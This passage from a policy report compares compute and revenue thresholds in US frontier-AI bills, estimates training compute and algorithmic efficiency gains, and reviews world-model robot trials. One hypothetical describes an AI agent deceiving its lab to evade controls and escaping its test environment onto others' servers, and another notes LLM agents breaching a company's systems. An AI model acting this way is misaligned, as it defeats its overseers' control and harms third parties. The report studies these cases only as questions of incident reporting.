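The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has the most detailed triggers of any bill in Congress. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to administer rules for frontier developers. It uses California's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model almost word for word, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but adds the condition that someone must make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. American courts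 usually read such phrases broadly, but a lab that used a model only for its own research might argue that it did not meet this condition.

The bill puts frontier developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the ones below it:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the government.
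- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also give a government-licensed organisation continuing access to check whether it is controlling catastrophic risk.

The July bill's lowest tier improves on the June draft, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. Under that draft, a rich lab with no sales could have trained a model of any size without having any duties. Under the July bill, the lab has some duties but stays in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires both revenue and spending.

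The revenue part is easy to meet. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, which one large customer could provide. The bill doesn't define gross revenue. If interest counted, a lab earning 4% on $1 billion of unspent investment would take in $40 million a year and meet the threshold in its second year. But accountants normally report interest separately, so the lab would have good grounds to object. Because the bill covers only labs that meet both parts of the test, it exempts a small but important group of labs with a great deal of money and almost no customers.

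The definition of an affiliate covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading AMD's direct ownership of a company like World Labs would not count. This is probably a drafting error, but a lab near a threshold would have reason to rely on it.

The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill says the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and it tells the Under Secretary to take account of progress in both hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper chips allow more small companies to reach 10^26 operations with unremarkable models, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it because developers can get the same abilities with fewer operations. If a new method matched a 10^26-operation model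 using 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to consider that but could not lower the threshold in response. The review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

A rule of this kind gives companies certainty and stops an agency from extending its own reach without asking Congress. But it is poorly suited to the risk from alternative-paradigm labs, because they are the companies most likely to develop dangerous systems that fall below the current threshold.

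The July bill would also have limited what states could do about the gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. That could leave California's yearly review, one of the few existing routes to a lower threshold, with little effect.

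In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under that version, a state could presumably set a lower compute threshold than the federal one.

### Other federal proposals

Two more bills followed within weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

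The comparison covers what the regulator could do but not the thresholds at which each bill would apply. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act applies to "frontier models" and "frontier labs", and Jacobs says it will adapt as the technology changes. These descriptions don't show whether it would cover a lab with an efficient new method, which depends on the definitions and on whether the regulator could lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

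The powers in these bills still matter for unusual labs, because only some of them depend on a model's release. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which would have little effect on a lab that releases nothing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into building frontier models. If the act covered a secretive lab, officials would see the lab's model even if customers never did. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

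The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill applies to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, and that a company offering such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

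A fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more operations as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, somewhat below the threshold in the other bills. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.2 × 10^26, and an unchanged model between those figures is no longer covered. Better algorithms weaken the dollar test just as they weaken a fixed count of operations, and falling prices weaken it further. The revenue test excludes even more companies, because $500 million must come from a single system. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, so it might not cover a breach by an unreleased model during internal testing, such as the breach at Hugging Face that preceded the bill.

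Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. A lab could reportedly qualify for the heavier duties through high research spending instead of revenue, so even one with no customers could be covered. The draft would reach further than the July FRONTIER Act in this respect, but it would restrict the companies it covered less. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it for letting evaluators certify themselves and for making the Commerce Department go to court to stop a dangerous model. The department could never set standards for what counts as safe, and the draft would override the state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state laws.

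Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would cover AI companies regardless of what models they build. A company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. AMI Labs and SSI are each worth more than $1 billion, so they appear to need approval from Congress under the proposal. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the proposal doesn't define an AI company, and it is a framework that hasn't been introduced as a bill.

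An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

None of these proposals is law, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce any that Congress does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects a push for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain. The thresholds could therefore change a good deal before anything passes.

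The known triggers compare as follows.

| Rule | Status | Compute | Generality | Revenue | Spending | Who may change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Must be a foundation model | None for basic duties; over $500 million a year for heavier ones | None | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | As California | Close to California's | As California | None | Legislature |
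| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | None known | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Bill | More than 10^26 operations | Must be a foundation model | None for basic duties; over $50 million or $5 billion in 36 months for higher tiers | At least $1 billion or $10 billion in 36 months, as well as the revenue | Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
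| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Over $100 million of computing | None known | At least $500 million a year from the system | None apart from computing cost | Unclear |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | None | None | None; a company value of $1 billion decides who grants the charter | None | Unclear |

### The four labs under American law

All four invented labs fall outside the California law, and almost certainly outside the other two laws. They would also fall outside the July FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Three of them are so far below the compute threshold that the other definitions don't need a careful reading.

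The small-language-model lab shows the contrast with Europe most clearly. There is little doubt that its text-generating model is a foundation model, but training it took 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of the American threshold. The lab would have duties under the EU's Act but none under the American laws on frontier models, even if its revenue were ten times as large.

The video lab used 5 × 10^23 operations and would need 200 times as many to reach the threshold. If it got there, its lawyers could reasonably argue that a model of states and actions doesn't meet the requirement for generality of output. But a model that large would probably predict a great many kinds of environment, which would make the argument harder to win.

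Lowering the compute threshold might not be enough to cover the biology lab. Its 10^24 operations are a hundredth of the American threshold. Even if a legislature lowered the threshold to that level, the lab could still argue that its model is not a foundation model because the lab designed it to produce one kind of output, genetic sequences. President Biden's revoked executive order had a separate, lower compute threshold for biological models, but none of the triggers in the table has an equivalent.

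The undisclosed-method lab is the closest to qualifying as a frontier developer. Its general agent is presumably a foundation model, and it has used 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the 10^26 threshold. If the agent kept learning, another 7 × 10^25 operations of updates would bring the total to the threshold. The lab's $1.5 billion in spending has no effect under California's law, and none under the FRONTIER Act while its compute stays below 10^26 operations.

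Suppose instead that the lab trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under California's SB 53, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. For a lab that never plans to release its model, this is stricter than the EU's rule. But SB 53 doesn't require the lab to announce that it has started. The lab has to publish a report only when it releases the model, and its revenue is too low for it to have to publish a safety framework. Its only other duties are to report critical incidents and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, though the law also protects staff who speak up. Unless something goes wrong or an employee comes forward, the state may never learn that the model exists.

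Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a lab's agent escapes from its test environment and runs for a day on someone else's servers, but hurts nobody. The lab would have to report the escape only if another category applied, for example because the agent had deceived the lab to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count loss of control even without an injury, so the lab would have to report the escape to the government.

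The lab would still be in that bill's lowest tier because it has no revenue, even though it has spent more than the $1 billion required for the large tier. It would therefore not have to register, publish a framework or hire an auditor. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the licensed organisations that must alert the Secretary to such a risk would work only with very large developers, and no comparable body would monitor this lab.

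If Congress changed "both" to "either" in the test for large developers, the lab would have to register, publish a framework and undergo audits as soon as it became a frontier developer. The change wouldn't affect the 3 × 10^25 model, because under the bill, spending counts only once a developer has passed the compute threshold.

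## Estimates of training compute, and how fast the need for it falls

Most of the rules described so far depend on the EU's compute thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP or the American one of 10^26. A lab with an unusual method may be below these thresholds because it can't afford more compute or doesn't want more. It may also stay below them while its models improve, if the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. The cost of compute is easy to estimate, but published estimates of how fast this requirement falls vary widely, from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

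### Calculating a model's compute

The rule of thumb behind the earlier estimates for language models is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The figure of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for the invented small-language-model lab comes from this formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approximation.

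The rule needs some care even with language models. Many recent ones use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N should include only the parameters each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

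Training compute is harder to estimate for video models because video has no natural equivalent of a token. Suppose a model cuts video into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels contains 2,048 blocks, while one of 64 frames at 384 by 384 contains 18,432, nine times as many. The number of hours of video used in training is therefore a poor guide to compute. A transformer also compares every block with every other block, and the compute this takes rises with the square of the number of blocks. The formula leaves out this step, which makes little difference for short texts but can matter a great deal for long clips.

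JEPA training complicates the estimate further because it uses two encoders. One skips many of a clip's blocks because they are hidden from it. The other encodes the whole clip to provide the target for the prediction. In Meta's V-JEPA video models, the training software doesn't adjust this second encoder directly, so each block takes about two operations per parameter instead of six. The correct multiplier depends on how much of the clip is hidden and on the size of each part of the network, which an outsider may not know.

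For such models, it is simpler to start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the useful operations each performed per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second (Barnett, 2025, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume that they perform useful operations at 40% of the peak rate, or 4 × 10^14 a second. This assumption can be checked against DeepSeek's report that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100, which works out to 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second.

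On this basis, the invented video lab's 5 × 10^23 FLOP took about 350,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running for 29 days. If the useful share were 20% instead of 40%, the same chip-hours would mean half as much compute, and at 60% they would mean one and a half times as much. That uncertainty rarely matters for a model far from a threshold, but an outsider would struggle to estimate compute within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts from companies.

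Another advantage of chip-hours is that someone other than the developer often has a record of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already log chip types and chip-hours for billing. These records work equally well for a chatbot and a world model, but they don't cover a lab that owns its chips, and no single cloud company has the total for a lab that uses several. Ansari also finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

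### Real systems and the thresholds

The following table applies both methods to real models. Apart from the last row, the figures are calculated from the developers' published parameters, tokens or hardware, and none is an audited total.

| System | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 3 days on 4 H100s | 4 × 10^20 | Less than a hundredth of 10^23 |
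| Liquid AI LFM2, 1.17 billion parameters | 10 trillion tokens | 7 × 10^22 | Just below 10^23 |
| Liquid AI LFM2.5, 1.17 billion parameters | 28 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^23 | Above 10^23 |
| V-JEPA 2, about 1 billion parameters | Size alone is not enough | No estimate | Would reach 10^23 after about 70,000 H100-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of 10^25 |
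| GPT-4.5 | Unexplained outside figure | 2 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |

The Tiny Recursive Model, from a Samsung laboratory, has 7 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. Its training compute is so low that no plausible error in the estimate would bring it near a threshold. The two Liquid AI models are the same size as each other and fall on different sides of the EU's threshold only because they were trained on different amounts of data.

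The GPT-4.5 figure is the least reliable because it comes from a reader's comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. The same discussion cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 successor to V3, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The table has no leading model from 2026 because the biggest American developers generally don't publish their compute totals.

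### What it costs to reach a threshold

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a rental price of $73 for three hours on a machine with eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour, though a large customer might pay closer to $2.

| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
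|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $210 million |

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, and a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost between a seventh and a fifth of that. The lab would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, and it would also have to pay its staff and cover failed runs. It could still afford the run, so if it stays below the threshold, the reason is its choice of method or the early stage of its research. Newer chips lower the cost only gradually. Barnett cites growth of about 1.3 times a year in the computing power a dollar buys, which cuts the cost of a fixed number of operations by roughly a quarter each year.

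A lab's total spending is a poor guide to its training compute. The hypothetical lab with an undisclosed method spent $1.5 billion, but its 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $40 million to $60 million, at most about 4% of that total. Salaries, experiments and idle chips could account for the rest. The small-language-model lab's training run would have cost less than $400,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several times that lab's yearly revenue of $20 million.

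### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly fall in the compute required. These gains can come from better network design, training procedures or data.

The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from the standard formula linking prediction error to parameters and data, assumed that the contribution of each parameter and each token grew exponentially over time, and fitted the growth rates to the results. They estimated that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a fall of about threefold a year. The estimate covers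 only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by one of the paper's contributors, gives a recalculated interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. It also describes the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 model treats every lab as having equally good methods at any given time. This could bias the result in either direction, and true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

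Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute under a fixed training recipe, and b captures the quality of the recipe. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 / 0.168) gives a fall in required compute of about sixfold a year.

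Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which reflects how much extra compute improves capability. If it improves capability only a little, better training recipes must explain more of the progress. The compute needed falls by an estimated factor of 4 a year based on the Llama 2 models and 20 based on the Llama 3.1 models. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress in efficiency.

MIRI's post reports a much faster rate, partly because it measures something different. Its measure, "catch-up", is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has first reached it. The post uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and a composite benchmark index for models from 2023 to 2025, and draws a line through the most efficient models at each level. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. The post's forecast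 for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a compute threshold because it concerns when a lab below the threshold can match a model above it. But the estimate is fragile, since the rates at individual capability levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some rest on two or three models. One critic in the comments argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed them, the estimate fell from 60 to 44 and the median didn't change, and the critic accepted that his objection was wrong. He still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra compute when answering. Even so, he predicted that the compute needed for one capability level would fall roughly thirteenfold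 in a year.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that suggests slower efficiency gains. New training runs combined public model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, which avoids having to guess what old methods would have achieved with more compute or different data. At 10^19 FLOP, efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about fifteenfold over six years. These runs were tiny and left out reasoning training, distillation and any methods that companies keep secret.

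If the compute needed for training falls by a constant factor r each year, it falls tenfold in ln(10) / ln(r) years and a thousandfold in three times as long. The American threshold is ten times the EU's higher threshold and a thousand times its lower one.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small-scale runs | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 5.1 years | 15 years |
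| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI essay, author's guess | 10× | 2–50× | 1 year | 3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | See above | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | See above | 7 months | 1.7 years |

For the small-language-model lab to match a 10^26-operation model with its current compute budget, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of about 560. That would take nearly six years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and a little over two years if it fell sixteenfold a year. By then, the best models would probably be more capable than the one the lab had matched. Whether the lab's model would be a concern depends on how dangerous that older model was.

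### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it doesn't hold for the biggest improvement of the past decade.

One study compared small transformers with an LSTM, the design that most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. By contrast, a transformer without most of the refinements added since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements save a roughly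 constant share of compute.

They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM by extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. The move to transformers and the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The correction came when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 could be as little as 20 times.

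The estimate extrapolates the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it means the averages in the table probably overstate the gains for labs that train small models. It also weakens the idea of a general rate of progress, because the yearly gain depends on the baseline. Modern transformers seem to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers keep making them bigger, but they show no yearly gain when measured against a plain transformer over the same period.

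Like the transformer, a new design might look ordinary in small tests and outperform existing designs only in a large training run. The lab itself might then not know how good the design was until it had paid for that run. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that some methods could be worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a theoretical case that developers with little compute will catch up anyway. They use a standard scaling formula in which the lowest possible prediction error for a given amount of compute C is

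L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute can remove. In the comparison, one developer always spends $1,000 on training, while a leader's spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year). The leader's advantage widens at first, then shrinks as both approach the same floor and the leader's extra money buys less and less improvement. With these values, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. With an older scaling formula, the peak comes after about ten years.

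If this is right, a compute threshold will eventually stop separating strong models from weak ones, because models on both sides will perform about equally well. But the result assumes that everyone gets the full benefit of better algorithms, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson all later worked on the experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. The result also concerns error in predicting a fixed body of text. A small difference in that error could still determine whether a model can finish a long task, and the three researchers find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps. They are also unsure whether their analysis holds for systems that learn from their own experience or from data they generate, since these can learn things that no fixed body of text contains. Several alternative-paradigm labs are trying to build such systems.

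### The compute needed to find a new method

A small lab may discover efficient methods as well as copy them. Barnett estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A researcher limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to a machine with eight H100s, could have developed about half of them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

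The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 28 hours on a single H100, which costs less than $100 at the prices above. The most important design in the field was therefore cheap to test, even allowing for the failed attempts that Barnett's figures leave out.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a less encouraging result for small labs. A University of Chicago team reviewed past improvements and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings can be reconciled. Barnett counted the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique, and gave minor refinements the same weight as major ones. The Chicago team focused on the major ones and the compute needed to show that they worked at full size. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but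 its advantage became clear only as other people scaled it up.

Research is also using more compute. In Barnett's data, the number of operations used to develop a technique grew about 2.5 times a year, and the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028 if that trend continued. A startup with a billion dollars could still afford many experiments of that size, and the EU doesn't count purely exploratory experiments toward the final model's compute total.

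### Compute that the totals miss

An essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff describes several ways a model's official compute total can understate its capability. The most important for small models is distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student's total would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio may not hold, since DistilBERT is old and tiny, but rules that count only the student's training would leave out most of the compute behind its abilities.

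Synthetic data has a similar effect. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that a stronger model had written, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data in some cases, while President Biden's revoked order did not. Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, can also use a lot of compute, and Epoch AI finds that current rules don't count it.

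Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, can improve capability far more per operation than other training, but a compute total that includes post-training counts all operations equally. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, while reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the compute. OpenAI has not confirmed how the models are related or how much compute it used, and o1 also uses more computation for each answer. A model well below a threshold could therefore outperform models that were above it a year earlier.

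These effects make the efficiency estimates harder to interpret. Some of the rapid catch-up in MIRI's data probably comes from small models that learned from larger ones, which someone else had already paid to train. A language-model startup can benefit from this, but a lab building JEPA models has no stronger world model to imitate, and a chatbot's text is of limited help to a network that predicts encodings of video.

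### What the trends can say about other designs

The trends are a reasonable guide for Liquid AI and Inception, whose models can take the same tests as ordinary chatbots. But the estimates don't show whether these particular designs are more efficient than a transformer. Testing that would require training both on the same data at several sizes.

Efficiency gains are harder to calculate between language models and world models, because an efficiency gain is a ratio between the compute that two methods need to do the same task. If a JEPA model can't write a paragraph and a chatbot can't predict the next state of a robot's surroundings, they have no common task on which to calculate the ratio. Developers could compare world models with each other, but that would give a new trend with its own starting point.

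Evidence from outside language suggests that such a trend would probably exist, but doesn't establish its rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months, or falling tenfold in about four and a half years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that choosing an easier or harder target could change the estimate by a factor of about ten. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study of reinforcement learning in video games and simulated physics, where the amount of experience a system needed halved every 5 to 18 months. This is a saving in data, which doesn't always mean an equal saving in compute.

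Much of the progress in language models may not carry over to other kinds of models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data gave a 12-fold gain over six years, while better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Better data mostly meant more careful filtering of web pages, which doesn't help a model that learns from video. A world-model lab would have to filter its own data, and it might quickly find large reductions in training compute because fewer people have looked for them.

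*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the history of language models to argue for a sudden jump. Its author says that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the limit of an approach quite soon, and he expects a future approach to need very little compute to reach human-level ability. If he is right, the requirement would drop once, by a large factor, and the yearly rates above would be irrelevant. But he calls the historical comparison weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model. The low compute requirement is his prediction about a method that doesn't yet exist, and the data on language models can't confirm it or rule it out.

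The best early evidence about a new design would be its results at several training sizes. Unlike a single impressive small model, these would show whether the design's performance improves faster with compute than a transformer's does.

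## Experiments on what alternative systems can do

In published experiments, world models and small puzzle-solving networks fall far short of the abilities that worry regulators. The best-documented world model can pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, but slowly and not every time. By contrast, agents built on large language models had broken into a real company's systems by July 2026. The published experiments are good evidence about the models that researchers have described, but much weaker evidence about unpublished models or what the same methods could do in two years.

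### How a world model learns and plans

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a JEPA model that Meta trained in two stages. In the first, it learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden blocks in each clip. Training makes this difference as small as possible:

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖

Here x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the whole clip, Δ marks where the hidden blocks are, and P is the predictor. The encoder E processes only x, while the encoder E′ processes y to produce the correct answers. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden blocks only. If the encoder gave every clip the same numbers, the predictions would match the correct answers exactly but carry no information about the clip. To prevent this, the software sets E′ to a slow-moving average of past versions of E.

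*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this kind of prediction as finding which encodings are compatible with the observed data. Some JEPA designs add a variable for what remains unknown, so one model can represent several possible futures.

Internet video doesn't record which action caused which change, so the model has to learn about actions in a second stage. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor received each frame along with the arm's position and its next movement. Seven numbers described each movement: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper.

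To use the model, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder converts this picture and the current camera image into encodings, z_goal and z. Planning software then searches for the action a that minimises

‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

where s is the arm's current position. It draws 800 candidate actions at random, runs each through the predictor and keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It draws the next batch from around these and repeats the process ten times. The robot then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

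### The robot trials

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Octo had already trained on more than a million recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from. Each model had ten attempts at each task in each lab.

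| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the margins of error are wide. A score of 65% means 13 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 82%. But the difference on placing a cup, 16 successes against 3, is too large to attribute to chance.

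The model's success in unfamiliar rooms after so little robot training is impressive, but it had a lot of help. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result. The software moved on from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. Planning each action took 16 seconds, so planning the 18 actions needed to move a cup took almost five minutes. NVIDIA's Cosmos, a world model that generates video, needed four minutes per action even though it considered only a tenth as many candidate actions, and it never completed the cup task.

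The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked throughout. The model had to infer directions from the image, which often didn't show the robot's base. Longer plans are harder because errors accumulate when one prediction feeds into the next, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a JEPA model with only 15 million parameters that learns directly from images. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models that depend on a large pretrained vision model, and performs competitively with them on simulated tasks.

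### When the encodings match the world

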